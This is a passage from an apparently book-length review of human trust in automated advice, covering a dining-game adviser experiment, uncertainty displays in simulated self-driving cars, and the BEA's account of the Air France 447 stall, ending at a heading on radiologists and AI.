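Even the error-free adviser made mistakes, mostly early on, when it had seen few of the co-diners' orders. Players did about as well as the worst adviser overall, but worse than a coin toss in the second game. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that the average player would have gained by following the advice, whatever its level of error. With the worst adviser, the gain would have been less than one percentage point. Someone who ordered lobster in every round would have scored 65%, more than either the average player or the worst adviser.

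The adviser's scores come from simulations. They may not hold for the versions with sliders, where the quality of the advice depended on the player's own estimates. No group played without an adviser, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done alone.

### Advice that players seldom read

Players never saw most of the advice, so their average compliance of 33% doesn't mean they rejected two thirds of it. They opened the adviser 25 times on average in 173 rounds. Schaffer counted a round as compliance if a player's order matched the last recommendation they had seen, and players who never looked scored zero. Someone who read the advice and then ordered at random would still match it about half the time, so the 33% average probably reflects many players who rarely or never looked. How often a player opened the adviser predicted compliance far better than anything else in Schaffer's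 analysis.

The measure also combines correct and incorrect advice, so it cannot show whether players could tell them apart. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) separated the two in rounds where people could see the right answer for themselves. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both this group and cadets at the United States Military Academy rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

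### Players who said they knew the game

Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with the dining game and similar games. Those who claimed more familiarity did worse on a test of the rules and chose the better dish slightly less often. Schaffer and colleagues therefore treat claimed familiarity as a sign that people overrate themselves.

The researchers analysed the results with a path model, a set of regressions fitted at the same time. Each link estimates how one measure changes with another, with the other measures in that regression held constant. In this model, players who claimed more familiarity trusted the adviser more but complied less. Players who did better on the rules test had higher awareness, and players with higher awareness complied more.

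| Link in the path model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Claimed familiarity and trust | 0.241 |
| Claimed familiarity and compliance | −0.289 |
| Claimed familiarity and score on the rules test | −0.408 |
| Score on the rules test and awareness | 0.258 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. Compliance had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so a player whose claimed familiarity was one standard deviation above average would comply about seven points less. By Schaffer's figures, a little under half of this drop came from the player opening the adviser less often.

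Oddly, the players who trusted the adviser more also followed it less. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some players exaggerated their trust out of politeness, or thought the adviser was good but that they were better. Some people may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. For both trust and familiarity, players rated how far they agreed with positive statements, such as "I trusted the Dining Guru." Players who claimed familiarity also expressed more trust in AI advisers before they had seen this one. The researchers removed people with suspicious patterns of answers, such as the same answer to every question, but deliberately kept inattentive players, who might agree with everything, fail the rules test and never open the adviser.

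Claimed familiarity with such games is an indirect measure of doubt. Players who claimed it had not said that the adviser was wrong, and they reported trusting it more than other players did. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) makes a similar distinction, arguing that people may reject good advice because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the AI.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured overconfidence more directly. Their 249 participants answered logic questions with an AI's advice, and the researchers compared how well people thought they had done with how well they had actually done. People who overestimated their performance followed the AI less. Explanations of the AI's advice did not help.

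A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then used the AI's advice somewhat better, but those who had underrated themselves used it significantly worse. He et al. suggest that learning how good they were made the second group feel superior to the AI.

### Why errors lowered compliance only with the sliders

Players who had to enter their own estimates complied less when the adviser made errors (coefficient −0.151). Among players with the automatic version, an opposite effect of 0.173 cancelled this reduction. Schaffer and colleagues infer that operating the adviser by hand helped players notice its mistakes, while automation made them complacent.

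The dissertation's figures suggest another explanation. With the automatic version, the largest errors led players to open the adviser about 14 more times, probably because its advice kept changing. This extra looking raised their compliance scores by about 0.26 standard deviations. But among players who looked equally often, errors lowered compliance by 0.24 standard deviations, so the two effects nearly cancelled. With the sliders, errors did not lead players to look more often, so compliance fell. Players with the automatic version may therefore have doubted the bad advice as much as those with the sliders did. If so, few of them identified the cause, since only one player commented that something was wrong with the adviser.

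### Low compliance and low awareness

During the second game, the researchers hid the screen and measured players' awareness with a SAGAT-style test. Players estimated how often they had ordered hot dogs and how often each co-diner copied each kind of order. Schaffer and colleagues had predicted that players with higher awareness would comply less. Instead, players who complied less had lower awareness. The link was weak, with a coefficient of no more than 0.23, and it has at least three possible explanations.

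Ignoring the adviser seems unlikely to have reduced players' awareness, because the unexplained versions displayed only the name of a dish, which told players little about how their co-diners behaved. Errors also lowered compliance among players with the sliders without significantly lowering their awareness. But if lower compliance did reduce awareness, the coefficients imply that errors would have lowered awareness by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the experiment to detect.

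Poor awareness could also reduce compliance, because a player who has lost track of her co-diners cannot see that a recommendation makes sense and may ignore it. The timing of the measurements does not show which came first, since the researchers tested awareness once, in the second game, and averaged compliance over all three.

Schaffer and colleagues prefer to explain the link by skill. They think able players both keep track of the game better and recognise that the adviser is worth following. The rules test supports this only in part. Its scores predicted awareness but had no significant direct link with compliance, so the knowledge it measured cannot fully explain why compliance and awareness went together. But eleven questions about the rules would miss much of what makes a good player, including attention, which could affect both: a player who was barely paying attention would neither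 open the adviser nor remember what her co-diners had ordered.

As in the ship experiments, some players who complied may also have simply agreed with the adviser. A player who knew the co-diners' rates would often order what a good adviser recommended anyway.

The experiment cannot rule out any of these explanations, because the researchers randomly assigned the adviser's features but let players decide whether to follow its advice. To do that, they would have had to make some players follow the advice and others ignore it, then compare their awareness. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people reject advice because they are watching the situation closely.

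The evidence that automation lowered awareness (−0.100) is firmer, because automation was randomly assigned. But the result may exaggerate the benefit of working an adviser by hand. Players who used the sliders had to enter much the same rates that the awareness test covered, so they had practised the answers. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper reports that the effect was statistically significant, but the published standard error of 0.085 is too large for that.

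Later experiments have not filled the gap. In Rodriguez's dissertation, *“Good Enough” Agents* (2023), 104 people worked with two AI agents to catch a moving target. Trust and situational awareness helped explain how the agents' reliability affected performance, but the agents took part in the chase rather than giving advice. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had 28 people guard computer servers with help from patrolling robots. The researchers measured trust, awareness and performance, but not how often people acted on the robots' alerts.

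### Explanations that backfired

In the dining game, explaining the advice raised compliance only among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity, from about 30% to about 40%. Among the quarter who claimed the most, explanations left compliance unchanged and lowered awareness. This suggests that self-confident players don't ignore advice simply because they can't see the reasons for it.

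Schaffer and colleagues describe this loss of awareness as automation bias, or excessive trust in a system, and suggest that the extra information overloaded players. Overload fits the result better than excessive trust, since these players did not follow the advice more often. The result also supports the earlier prediction that studying an adviser's reasoning can draw attention away from the situation.

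Schaffer estimates that explanations raised the share of better orders by about three percentage points with the error-free adviser and lowered it by about one with the worst adviser. *Quantitative Modeling of Dynamic Human-Agent Cognition* (Schaffer, Humann and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same data, argues that explanations exposed the adviser's errors and led players to reject advice that was still better than their own judgement. That could explain a loss when the errors were smaller, but it is a weaker explanation for the worst adviser, which was hardly better than the players. The worst adviser's bar charts also showed false estimates of what each dish would earn, so players who believed them may have misjudged the game.

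*Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019), another study of the same players, supports this possibility. It compared scores on the rules test before and after the games. The average rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, but explanations, sliders and errors each significantly reduced what players learned. The researchers had expected errors to increase learning, presumably by making players think for themselves. Players learned most from an accurate, automatic adviser that explained nothing.

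Explanations did help players understand how the automatic adviser worked, which the 2020 analysis separates from awareness of the game. Players who understood the adviser better complied more and chose the better dish more often. But the test of understanding included a question about whether a player could do best by always ordering what the adviser recommended, so the test partly measured faith in its advice. When players also had to work the sliders, explanations worsened their understanding of the adviser and increased their mental workload.

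Even a clear explanation may not change the mind of a player who thinks she is doing well. She sees the points she earned but not those she would have earned by following the adviser. Schaffer and colleagues compare her to a first-time gym-goer who refuses a coach and never finds out how much time she has wasted. The 2020 analysis suggests that an adviser could show users afterwards how they would have done by following its advice.

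## A self-driving car that shows how unsure it is

Showing users afterwards how they would have done by following an aid comes too late to help a driver avoid a crash. A self-driving car could instead display its uncertainty, meaning how likely it is that it can't handle the current situation. The driver could then trust the car on easy stretches of road and doubt it on hard ones.

Researchers have mostly tested such displays for conditional (Level 3) automation. The driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to do other things but must take over when the car signals, and by then she may have lost track of the traffic. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an uncertainty display prevents this. The 34 participants sat in a simulator at Loughborough University in England while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes.

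The fog thickened and thinned along the way. Fog scatters the pulses that some self-driving cars use to sense their surroundings, so drivers have good reason to doubt those cars in fog. Half the drivers had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel. Its rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in the thickest fog, and the panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other drivers didn't have this display, but they could see the fog if they looked up.

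Everyone also did a search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console, deciding whether a field of letters contained an S or a blue letter. Near the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle. With seven seconds left before a collision, a sound and a flashing panel signalled the driver to take over, and the automation switched off. Another car was overtaking on the right, so the driver could not change lanes immediately.

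### Trust and attention in the fog

During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked participants how far they trusted the car at that moment, as a percentage. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), gives the averages at each level of fog:

| Visibility | Heartbeat displayed | Trust without display | Trust with display | Searches per minute without display | Searches per minute with display |
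|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 76.8% | 76.7% | 28.7 | 24.6 |
| 701 m | 80 | 72.3% | 63.2% | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| 396 m | 110 | 78.7% | 42.9% | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| 91 m | 140 | – | – | 27.5 | 14.4 |

In clear weather, the two groups trusted the car equally. As the fog thickened, trust fell steeply among drivers with the display but stayed about the same among those without it. The table has no trust ratings for the thickest fog, in which the takeover happened.

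The drivers' eyes followed the same pattern. Kunze and colleagues compared the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, with the 40 seconds before that, when the weather was clear:

| Share of time spent looking at | Without display, clear | Without display, fog | With display, clear | With display, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road | 10.2% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 34.4% |
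| The search task | 45.4% | 45.2% | 27.2% | 6.5% |
| The uncertainty display | – | – | 4.5% | 11.4% |

The shares add up to only about half the time, so the eye-tracking missed much of it. Still, the difference is large. In the fog, drivers with the display glanced at the road or the instruments about once every two seconds, while drivers without it did so once every ten seconds.

All participants had heard before the drive that automated cars are imperfect and may need a human to take over. Despite this general warning, the drivers without the display did not look up more when the fog came down. They may not have known that fog affects the car's sensors, or may have been too busy with the tablet to think about it.

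### Awareness and the takeover

Midway through the drive, the researchers gave a SAGAT test. The traffic was the same as in the later takeover, but without the stopped vehicle. Drivers had to say which lane they were in, whether other vehicles were nearby, where those vehicles were and how fast the closest one was moving relative to them.

Drivers with the display answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for those without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the test treated the 68 answers in each group as independent when they came from only 17 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The gap came mostly from the first two questions. The groups differed by two people on the position of other vehicles and by one on their speed. The questions mainly tested perception, so they show little about whether drivers understood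 the situation or could anticipate what would happen next.

The takeover was safer with the display. Kunze and colleagues measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. Its minimum averaged 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without it. Drivers with the display also reacted slightly sooner (2.1 seconds after the request, compared with 2.4), but the difference was not significant. According to the article, they also swerved less sharply. In the thesis, the averages for the same experiment are different, and there is no significant difference in swerving.

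Drivers with the display may have done better because they had watched the road beforehand. A driver who did so could learn which lane she was in and what was beside her, which she needed to know to steer around an obstacle. Spotting the stopped vehicle early probably does not explain the difference. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 220 metres in seven seconds, but visibility was only 91 metres, so the stopped vehicle would have come into view about three seconds before impact, well after the request.

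### How doubt at the right time can raise awareness

Kunze and colleagues explain the results as a chain of effects. When the heartbeat speeds up, the driver learns that the car has become less reliable, and her trust drops accordingly. She then has more reason to watch the road than to continue the search task, so she looks up and takes in the traffic. If the car requests a takeover, she already has much of the information she needs and can spend the remaining seconds deciding what to do. If the fog clears instead, her trust recovers and she returns to the tablet.

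General distrust can't produce this sequence, because it doesn't show the driver when to look. Suppose she is willing to watch the road for a fifth of a journey. If she doubts the car equally throughout, the chance that she is watching when it fails is 20%. Now suppose a display indicates high uncertainty for a quarter of the journey, and 90% of failures happen during that time. If she does all her watching then, she can watch for 80% of that period and will be watching for 72% of failures (0.9 × 0.8), with the same total time spent watching.

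The display helps her in this example because the periods it marks as uncertain make up 25% of the journey but contain 90% of the failures. If failures were no more common in those periods than at other times, the display would be useless. The heartbeat also had the advantage of varying widely, unlike the confidence figures in the ship experiment, which barely varied and did not help.

The chain is plausible, but the experiment did not test every link. The red flash could have drawn drivers' eyes without changing their trust. Kunze and colleagues estimated that drivers completed 0.064 fewer searches per minute for each percentage point that their trust fell. Among drivers with the display, trust fell by 34 points between the clearest weather and the thickest fog in which they rated it. By that estimate, the drop in trust would account for about two fewer searches per minute, but drivers completed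 over seven fewer. Trust ratings based on one question are imprecise, so the estimate may be too low. Even so, much of the shift in attention may have come from the flash, or from drivers knowing that a fast heartbeat meant they might soon have to take over.

### Displays that raise trust and displays that lower it

Two earlier experiments also found that uncertainty displays make takeovers safer or faster, but their results on trust differ. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of an uncertain face that appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about the car's limits, yet they trusted the car more.

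Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but took over faster. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) write in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* that drivers who saw the bars also trusted the car less.

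These results are compatible if general trust in the car differs from trust in it at a particular moment. A driver may think well of a car that warns her of its limits, and still doubt it when the warning appears. But Kunze's drivers did not trust the car more in clear weather with the heartbeat display, so a display that lowers trust in bad conditions does not necessarily raise it in good ones. The results also show that total time watching the road is a poor measure of safety, since Helldin's drivers could safely look away and use the bars to judge when to look back.

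Information about the road can also raise awareness without causing doubt. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers do a search task in a simulated car that could not steer around stopped vehicles. On one drive they heard no messages, on another they heard about obstacles ahead, and on a third they also heard what to do. With more information, drivers rated their own awareness higher, trusted the car more and did better on the search task. The messages described the obstacle directly, so drivers had less need to find it themselves. Self-ratings of awareness are less trustworthy than SAGAT scores, however.

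### The effort of watching another display

Drivers with the heartbeat display rated their effort at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for drivers without it. The five other workload ratings, including mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly. In interviews, drivers complained that they had to keep checking the display for changes. Even in clear weather, those with the display completed about four fewer searches per minute than those without it.

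In the fog, they spent about a third as much time looking at the display as at the road. Their doubt therefore made them watch the traffic more and also watch the aid, as the two predictions in the opening section describe. The first effect was larger in this experiment, but 20 minutes is a short time. Kunze and colleagues warn that drivers may stop making the effort after long periods in which nothing goes wrong, and they cite earlier research in which people who monitored such displays for a long time missed changes.

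Part of the extra workload in the first experiment came from where the information appeared, and a better display can avoid that part. In a later experiment in his thesis, Kunze compared the visual display with a peripheral one, designed so that drivers could notice it without looking straight at it. Drivers found the peripheral display easier to monitor. When uncertainty was highest, drivers with the peripheral display spent 45% of the time looking at the road and 1% looking at the display, compared with 32% and 8% for those with the visual display. Trust fell about as much with either display, from over 85% at the lowest uncertainty to around 30% at the highest.

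Kunze also tested a display that showed separate uncertainties for different driving functions, and concluded that designers who add such detail need to watch its effect on workload, which could rise again. One participant preferred a single indication because, if one function failed, they would not trust the others and would take over completely.

### When a display is not enough

People may ignore an uncertainty display if they have something more interesting to look at. Gerber and colleagues had 215 people in a simulated Level 3 car watch entertaining videos on a head-up display, which places images in the driver's view of the road. One group saw only the video. A second group also saw bars beside it that grew and changed from green to red as the car's uncertainty rose. For a third group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound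 continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the message.

The interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road, and more so when the bars had warned them an interruption was coming. Without interruptions, the bars made monitoring worse than it was with the video alone. Gerber and colleagues conclude that interrupting the video may be safer than adding another peripheral display.

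One explanation is that the bars gave people something else to look at beside the video. Another is that people relied on the bars for monitoring and did not look up when the bars turned red. Kunze's drivers had a dull search task, which was probably easier to abandon than a video, and their panel flashed when uncertainty rose. Gerber and colleagues studied gaze and usability, so their results do not show how much the extra looking improved awareness or takeovers.

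### Failures that come without warning

An uncertainty display also depends on the car detecting that it is in difficulty. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) compared a continuous display of the car's reliability with a simple takeover request six seconds before a failure, using failures with and without a visible cause on the road. When there was a visible cause, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the request. They were also more aware of the situation than when there was no visible cause. The advantage of showing doubt early therefore seems to depend on whether drivers can see the cause when they look up.

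In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. A heartbeat display would stay at a calm 50 beats a minute, giving a driver who relied on it a reason to keep looking away. A display that is usually right could therefore make the rare silent failure more dangerous. In the earlier example, a driver who watches the road only when uncertainty is high would miss all the failures at other times, while a driver with general doubt would catch a fifth of them.

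Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays that might reveal silent failures. Their 48 drivers used a simulated Level 2 car, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. One group had a head-up display that drew boxes around the objects the car detected, and another saw a green line showing the car's planned path. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clues on the display were a missing box or a green line running through the hazard.

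Compared with no display, the boxes raised awareness by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The planned path did not significantly raise awareness, but it raised trust by 16 points, and the two together raised trust by 21 points, on a scale where the average was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after each hazard, so the planned path raised their trust in a car that had just failed. The combined display also led to lower awareness than the boxes alone, perhaps because the path distracted drivers from what the car had missed.

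Drivers took over in time in about 85% of cases. Those who reported higher awareness were more likely to do so, and Wang and colleagues infer that the displays help drivers take over by making them more aware. But the displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers also rated their awareness after taking over or failing to, so succeeding may have raised their ratings. With 12 drivers for each display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

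There is much less research on real roads. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams while supervising a car that only appeared to drive itself and responding to takeover requests. The assessors treated continuous awareness of the traffic as a condition for trusting the car, and wanted the car to be transparent and predictable. Experts who know that a study is examining how they supervise a car are unlikely to neglect the road, so their comments are weak evidence of how an ordinary driver would respond to a rising heartbeat after months of uneventful journeys.

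## Air France flight 447: a true warning among false readings

Airline pilots also supervise automation through long, uneventful hours, and may then have seconds to take over. Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. It was stalled for most of that time. A stall warning had correctly sounded, but none of the three pilots ever said that the aircraft was stalling.

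*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years later. The pilots had good reason to doubt some of their instruments. They may have come to doubt a true warning as well, much as people in some of the laboratory experiments who doubted a system's alarms also came to doubt it when it gave no alarm.

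### Probes, stalls and steering bars

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Computers calculate it by comparing the pressure in the tubes with that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, one each for the captain's display, the copilot's display and a standby instrument. In some clouds, ice crystals collect in the tubes faster than the heaters can melt them. The displayed speed then drops, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

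A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, increases. Beyond a certain angle, lift falls and the wing stalls. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but they drop this protection when they can't determine the airspeed. The pilot then depends on the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" and a sound like a cricket.

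The flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar shows which way to bank. A pilot who keeps the bars centred follows the path the computers have calculated.

### From a speed fault to a stall

The captain had left to rest at about 2:02 Coordinated Universal Time. The copilot flying the aircraft had 807 hours of experience on that type of plane, and the copilot monitoring him had 4,479. They were cruising at 35,000 feet at the edge of a cloud layer, in light turbulence.

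At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. Ice had probably blocked the speed probes. The flying copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up while struggling to level the wings. The left display falsely showed the speed falling from about 275 knots to 60. The displayed altitude also dropped by about 300 feet, because the computers use the measured speed to correct it. The copilot may have pulled up partly to regain height that the aircraft had probably not lost.

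About five seconds later, the stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. The warning was correct, because the flying copilot had pulled back on the stick and raised the angle of attack above the warning threshold. "What is that?" asked the monitoring copilot. At 2:10:16 he said, correctly, that they had lost the speed readings. He then read out fault messages, none of which indicated that the speeds were unreliable, although several computers had detected the problem.

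The aircraft was soon climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. The monitoring copilot told his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left display recovered and correctly showed 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. The monitoring copilot then switched his colleague's display to another speed source. That source was still wrong and the original was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

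At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and continued for 54 seconds. The flying copilot set maximum thrust but kept raising the nose. The aircraft began to shake, as it does near a stall. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three displays showed the correct speed, 185 knots. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. "I don't have control of the plane at all," the flying copilot said. His colleague briefly took over, but the flying copilot took control back without saying so.

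The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the measured speeds became too low for the computers to accept, and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was back at 35,000 feet but falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The flying copilot said he had the impression they were going fast, reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. At 2:12:02 he said he had no more displays, and his colleague said they had no valid indications. Both statements were too broad, since 90 seconds later the flying copilot could still read the altitude as the aircraft approached 10,000 feet.

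For a time, both copilots moved their sticks at once. The flying copilot then told his colleague to take over. A ground-proximity alarm sounded at 2:14:17, and the recordings ended 11 seconds later. The nose was 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, so if there was little wind, the air was meeting the wings at an angle of about 60 degrees.

| Time | Displayed speeds | Stall warning | Flight director bars |
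|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05–2:10:36 | Left and standby false for most of the time; right false at times | Two brief, true warnings | On and off, pointing first down and then up |
| 2:10:36–2:10:51 | Left true, standby false, right uncertain | Silent | On and off, then slightly nose-up |
| 2:10:51–2:11:45 | Left true; all three true after about 15 seconds | Continuous and true | Aiming for a climb until 2:11:40 |
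| 2:11:45–2:14:28 | Often too low for the computers to accept | True when on; silence false | Almost always absent |

### Why lowering the nose brought back the alarm

The stall warning uses its own sensors to measure the angle of attack. But if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angles and the warning stops. The designers wanted to avoid false alarms and reasoned that the sensors need enough airflow to work. They had not allowed for an aircraft falling so steeply that its probes could no longer measure its speed properly.

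When the flying copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the computers treated the angle-of-attack reading as valid again. The angle was still above 35 degrees, so the stall warning sounded. When he mistakenly raised the nose, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped. The warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice he appears to have responded by pulling the nose up.

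Every stall warning that night was true, but from 2:11:45 the absence of a warning did not mean that the aircraft was safe. A pilot who trusted the system completely could have thought he had fixed the problem when the warning stopped. The captain could have been misled in a similar way, because he probably heard the warning as he approached the cockpit, and it stopped just after he came in.

This flaw cannot explain why the copilots did not recover during the 54 seconds of continuous warning. By the time the warning stopped, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees, and the BEA doubts that a crew could have recovered unless it was exceptionally determined and understood the situation.

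The false speeds had also affected the first stall warnings, because the warning threshold depends on speed and a low reading raises it. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the second brief warning should have lasted about two seconds longer, and another two-second warning should have followed. The copilots instead heard fragments that they could easily have mistaken for a glitch.

Blocked probes could therefore suppress a stall warning but not cause one. A pilot who knew this could have doubted the speeds and still believed the warning. But in 2004 an Airbus manual had given pilots a reason to think otherwise by listing an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude readings.

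### Bars that pointed up

The flight director's bars disappear when it has fewer than two valid sources of speed data, and they return automatically when two sources agree again. The autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot switches them back on.

Before the fault, the flight director bars had helped the pilots hold their altitude. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate of climb. From 2:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The computers had presumably adopted the aircraft's rate of climb at the moment the bars returned, so the bars directed the pilots to continue a climb that the copilot had started by mistake. Only a change in the text on the display indicated the new target, and neither copilot mentioned it.

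The BEA thinks the flying copilot probably tried to follow the flight director bars during the long stall warning, when he kept the nose close to the position they indicated. It also suggests that the bars seemed more credible because they had disappeared and come back. Since the bars vanish when the data are bad, pilots could reasonably assume they are right when visible. If he followed them and dismissed the stall warning, he doubted the indication that was correct.

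The bars cannot explain the start of the climb, though, because he had already pulled up sharply while they were absent. He also kept pulling after they disappeared at 2:11:40. His steering matched the bars, but this is weak evidence that he followed them, because his own climb probably set their target.

### Whether the crew disbelieved the warning

The best evidence for disbelief in the stall warning comes from other crews. The BEA collected accounts of 17 similar incidents and found that crews noticed the warning but were surprised by it, and many considered it inconsistent with the situation. In a detailed study of 13 incidents, the warning sounded in nine. Turbulence had briefly pushed the angle of attack over the threshold, so the warnings were technically true, but the danger usually passed without a drastic response. Some crews did respond, with five deliberate descents after a stall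 warning.

This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that airline pilots hardly ever hear a stall warning, so the copilots of flight 447 are unlikely to have learned to ignore it from long experience. If they doubted it, the two fragmentary warnings and the obviously false speed readings are more likely reasons.

The copilot flying the aircraft may also have thought it was going too fast, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him. He had reduced thrust shortly before the long warning. One fault message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. A probe had just cleared, which probably caused an arrow on his display to indicate rapid acceleration. His training had linked shaking to excessive speed as well as to stalls, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

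The pilot at the controls set maximum thrust just after the stall warning began, which suggests that he heard it and took it seriously. The stall procedure required pilots to add thrust and lower the nose at the same time. For a warning just after take-off, however, it called for a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, and he may have remembered that version. Soon afterwards he asked whether he really had maximum thrust, perhaps because he believed the warning and could not see why his response was failing.

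The copilots may not have registered the stall warning. An alert that they had left their assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload missed sounds, especially when the sounds conflicted with what they saw. The speed limits were missing from the display, so nothing on it specifically indicated a stall. This explanation fits the monitoring copilot better, because he was busy calling the captain and did not touch the thrust.

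Startle best explains why the flying copilot first pulled up. He did so before the first stall warning, so doubt about the warning cannot have been the cause. In a simulation without his inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but stayed at nearly the same height for most of the next minute. Startle explains less well why he kept pulling. In the 13 similar incidents, crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

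Poor training could have led to the same mistake whether or not the copilots believed the warning. Neither had practised flying by hand or recovering from a stall at high altitude. Their stall practice had been at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Simulators also could not reproduce a full stall. In cruise, the warning threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack. Pilots also commonly believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only while its normal protections work.

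These explanations can all be partly right, and the BEA does not choose between them. Disbelief may have kept the copilots from lowering the nose after 2:10:51, but the evidence that they disbelieved the warning is indirect. Startle explains the climb better than disbelief does, and lack of training is enough to explain the wrong response.

### A procedure for doubtful speeds

The copilots correctly identified the speed fault within 11 seconds, but they lacked a clear idea of what to trust instead. Air France had a procedure for this, whose French name means "flight with doubtful airspeed". It required pilots to turn off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director, and to rely instead on flying at a known nose angle and thrust.

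The crew never called for the procedure, and the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 other crews had applied it. Some pilots in similar incidents thought it applied only when the speeds were in doubt, and they were sure the speeds were wrong. The crew of flight 447 had trained for a speed fault a few months earlier, but the exercise did not include the many messages they faced that night.

Without a reliable reference, the copilots only partly reached the first of the three levels of situational awareness. They perceived the loss of speed readings and the climb, but did not understand that the climb was slowing the aircraft, so they could not anticipate the stall.

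### What the recorders leave out

The recorders stored about 1,300 measurements and two hours of sound, which show how the pilots moved the controls, what they said and when each warning sounded. They did not record where anyone looked or the speed on the flying copilot's display, and investigators had to calculate where the flight director bars had been.

The cockpit recordings cannot show what a pilot believed. A copilot who says nothing about a stall warning may not have heard it, may have dismissed it or may have been too busy to speak. The monitoring copilot's question "What is that?" is also ambiguous. The BEA takes it to mean that he considered the warning irrelevant, but he may not have recognised such a short sound.

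The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. The copilots had only 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning to work out which readings were true, while investigators had months. The outcome also makes their possible doubt look worse than that of other crews who considered the same warning inconsistent and landed safely. All the aircraft in the 13 incidents stayed within their safe limits. Dismissing a brief stall warning may usually do little harm in level flight, but it is far more dangerous in a steep climb.

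### Changes to warnings and displays

The BEA asked European regulators to review whether the stall warning should keep working at very low measured speeds, and to decide when a visual signal should accompany the sound. It also asked them to consider a dedicated warning to pilots when the computers detected a fault such as blocked probes. It asked both European and American regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which pilots could not see directly on this aircraft.

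The BEA recommended reviewing whether pilots should have to switch the flight director's bars back on after they disappear. It also wanted the bars either to disappear or to give suitable guidance during a stall warning.

A French court cleared Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

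## Radiologists who discount or defer to an AI reader

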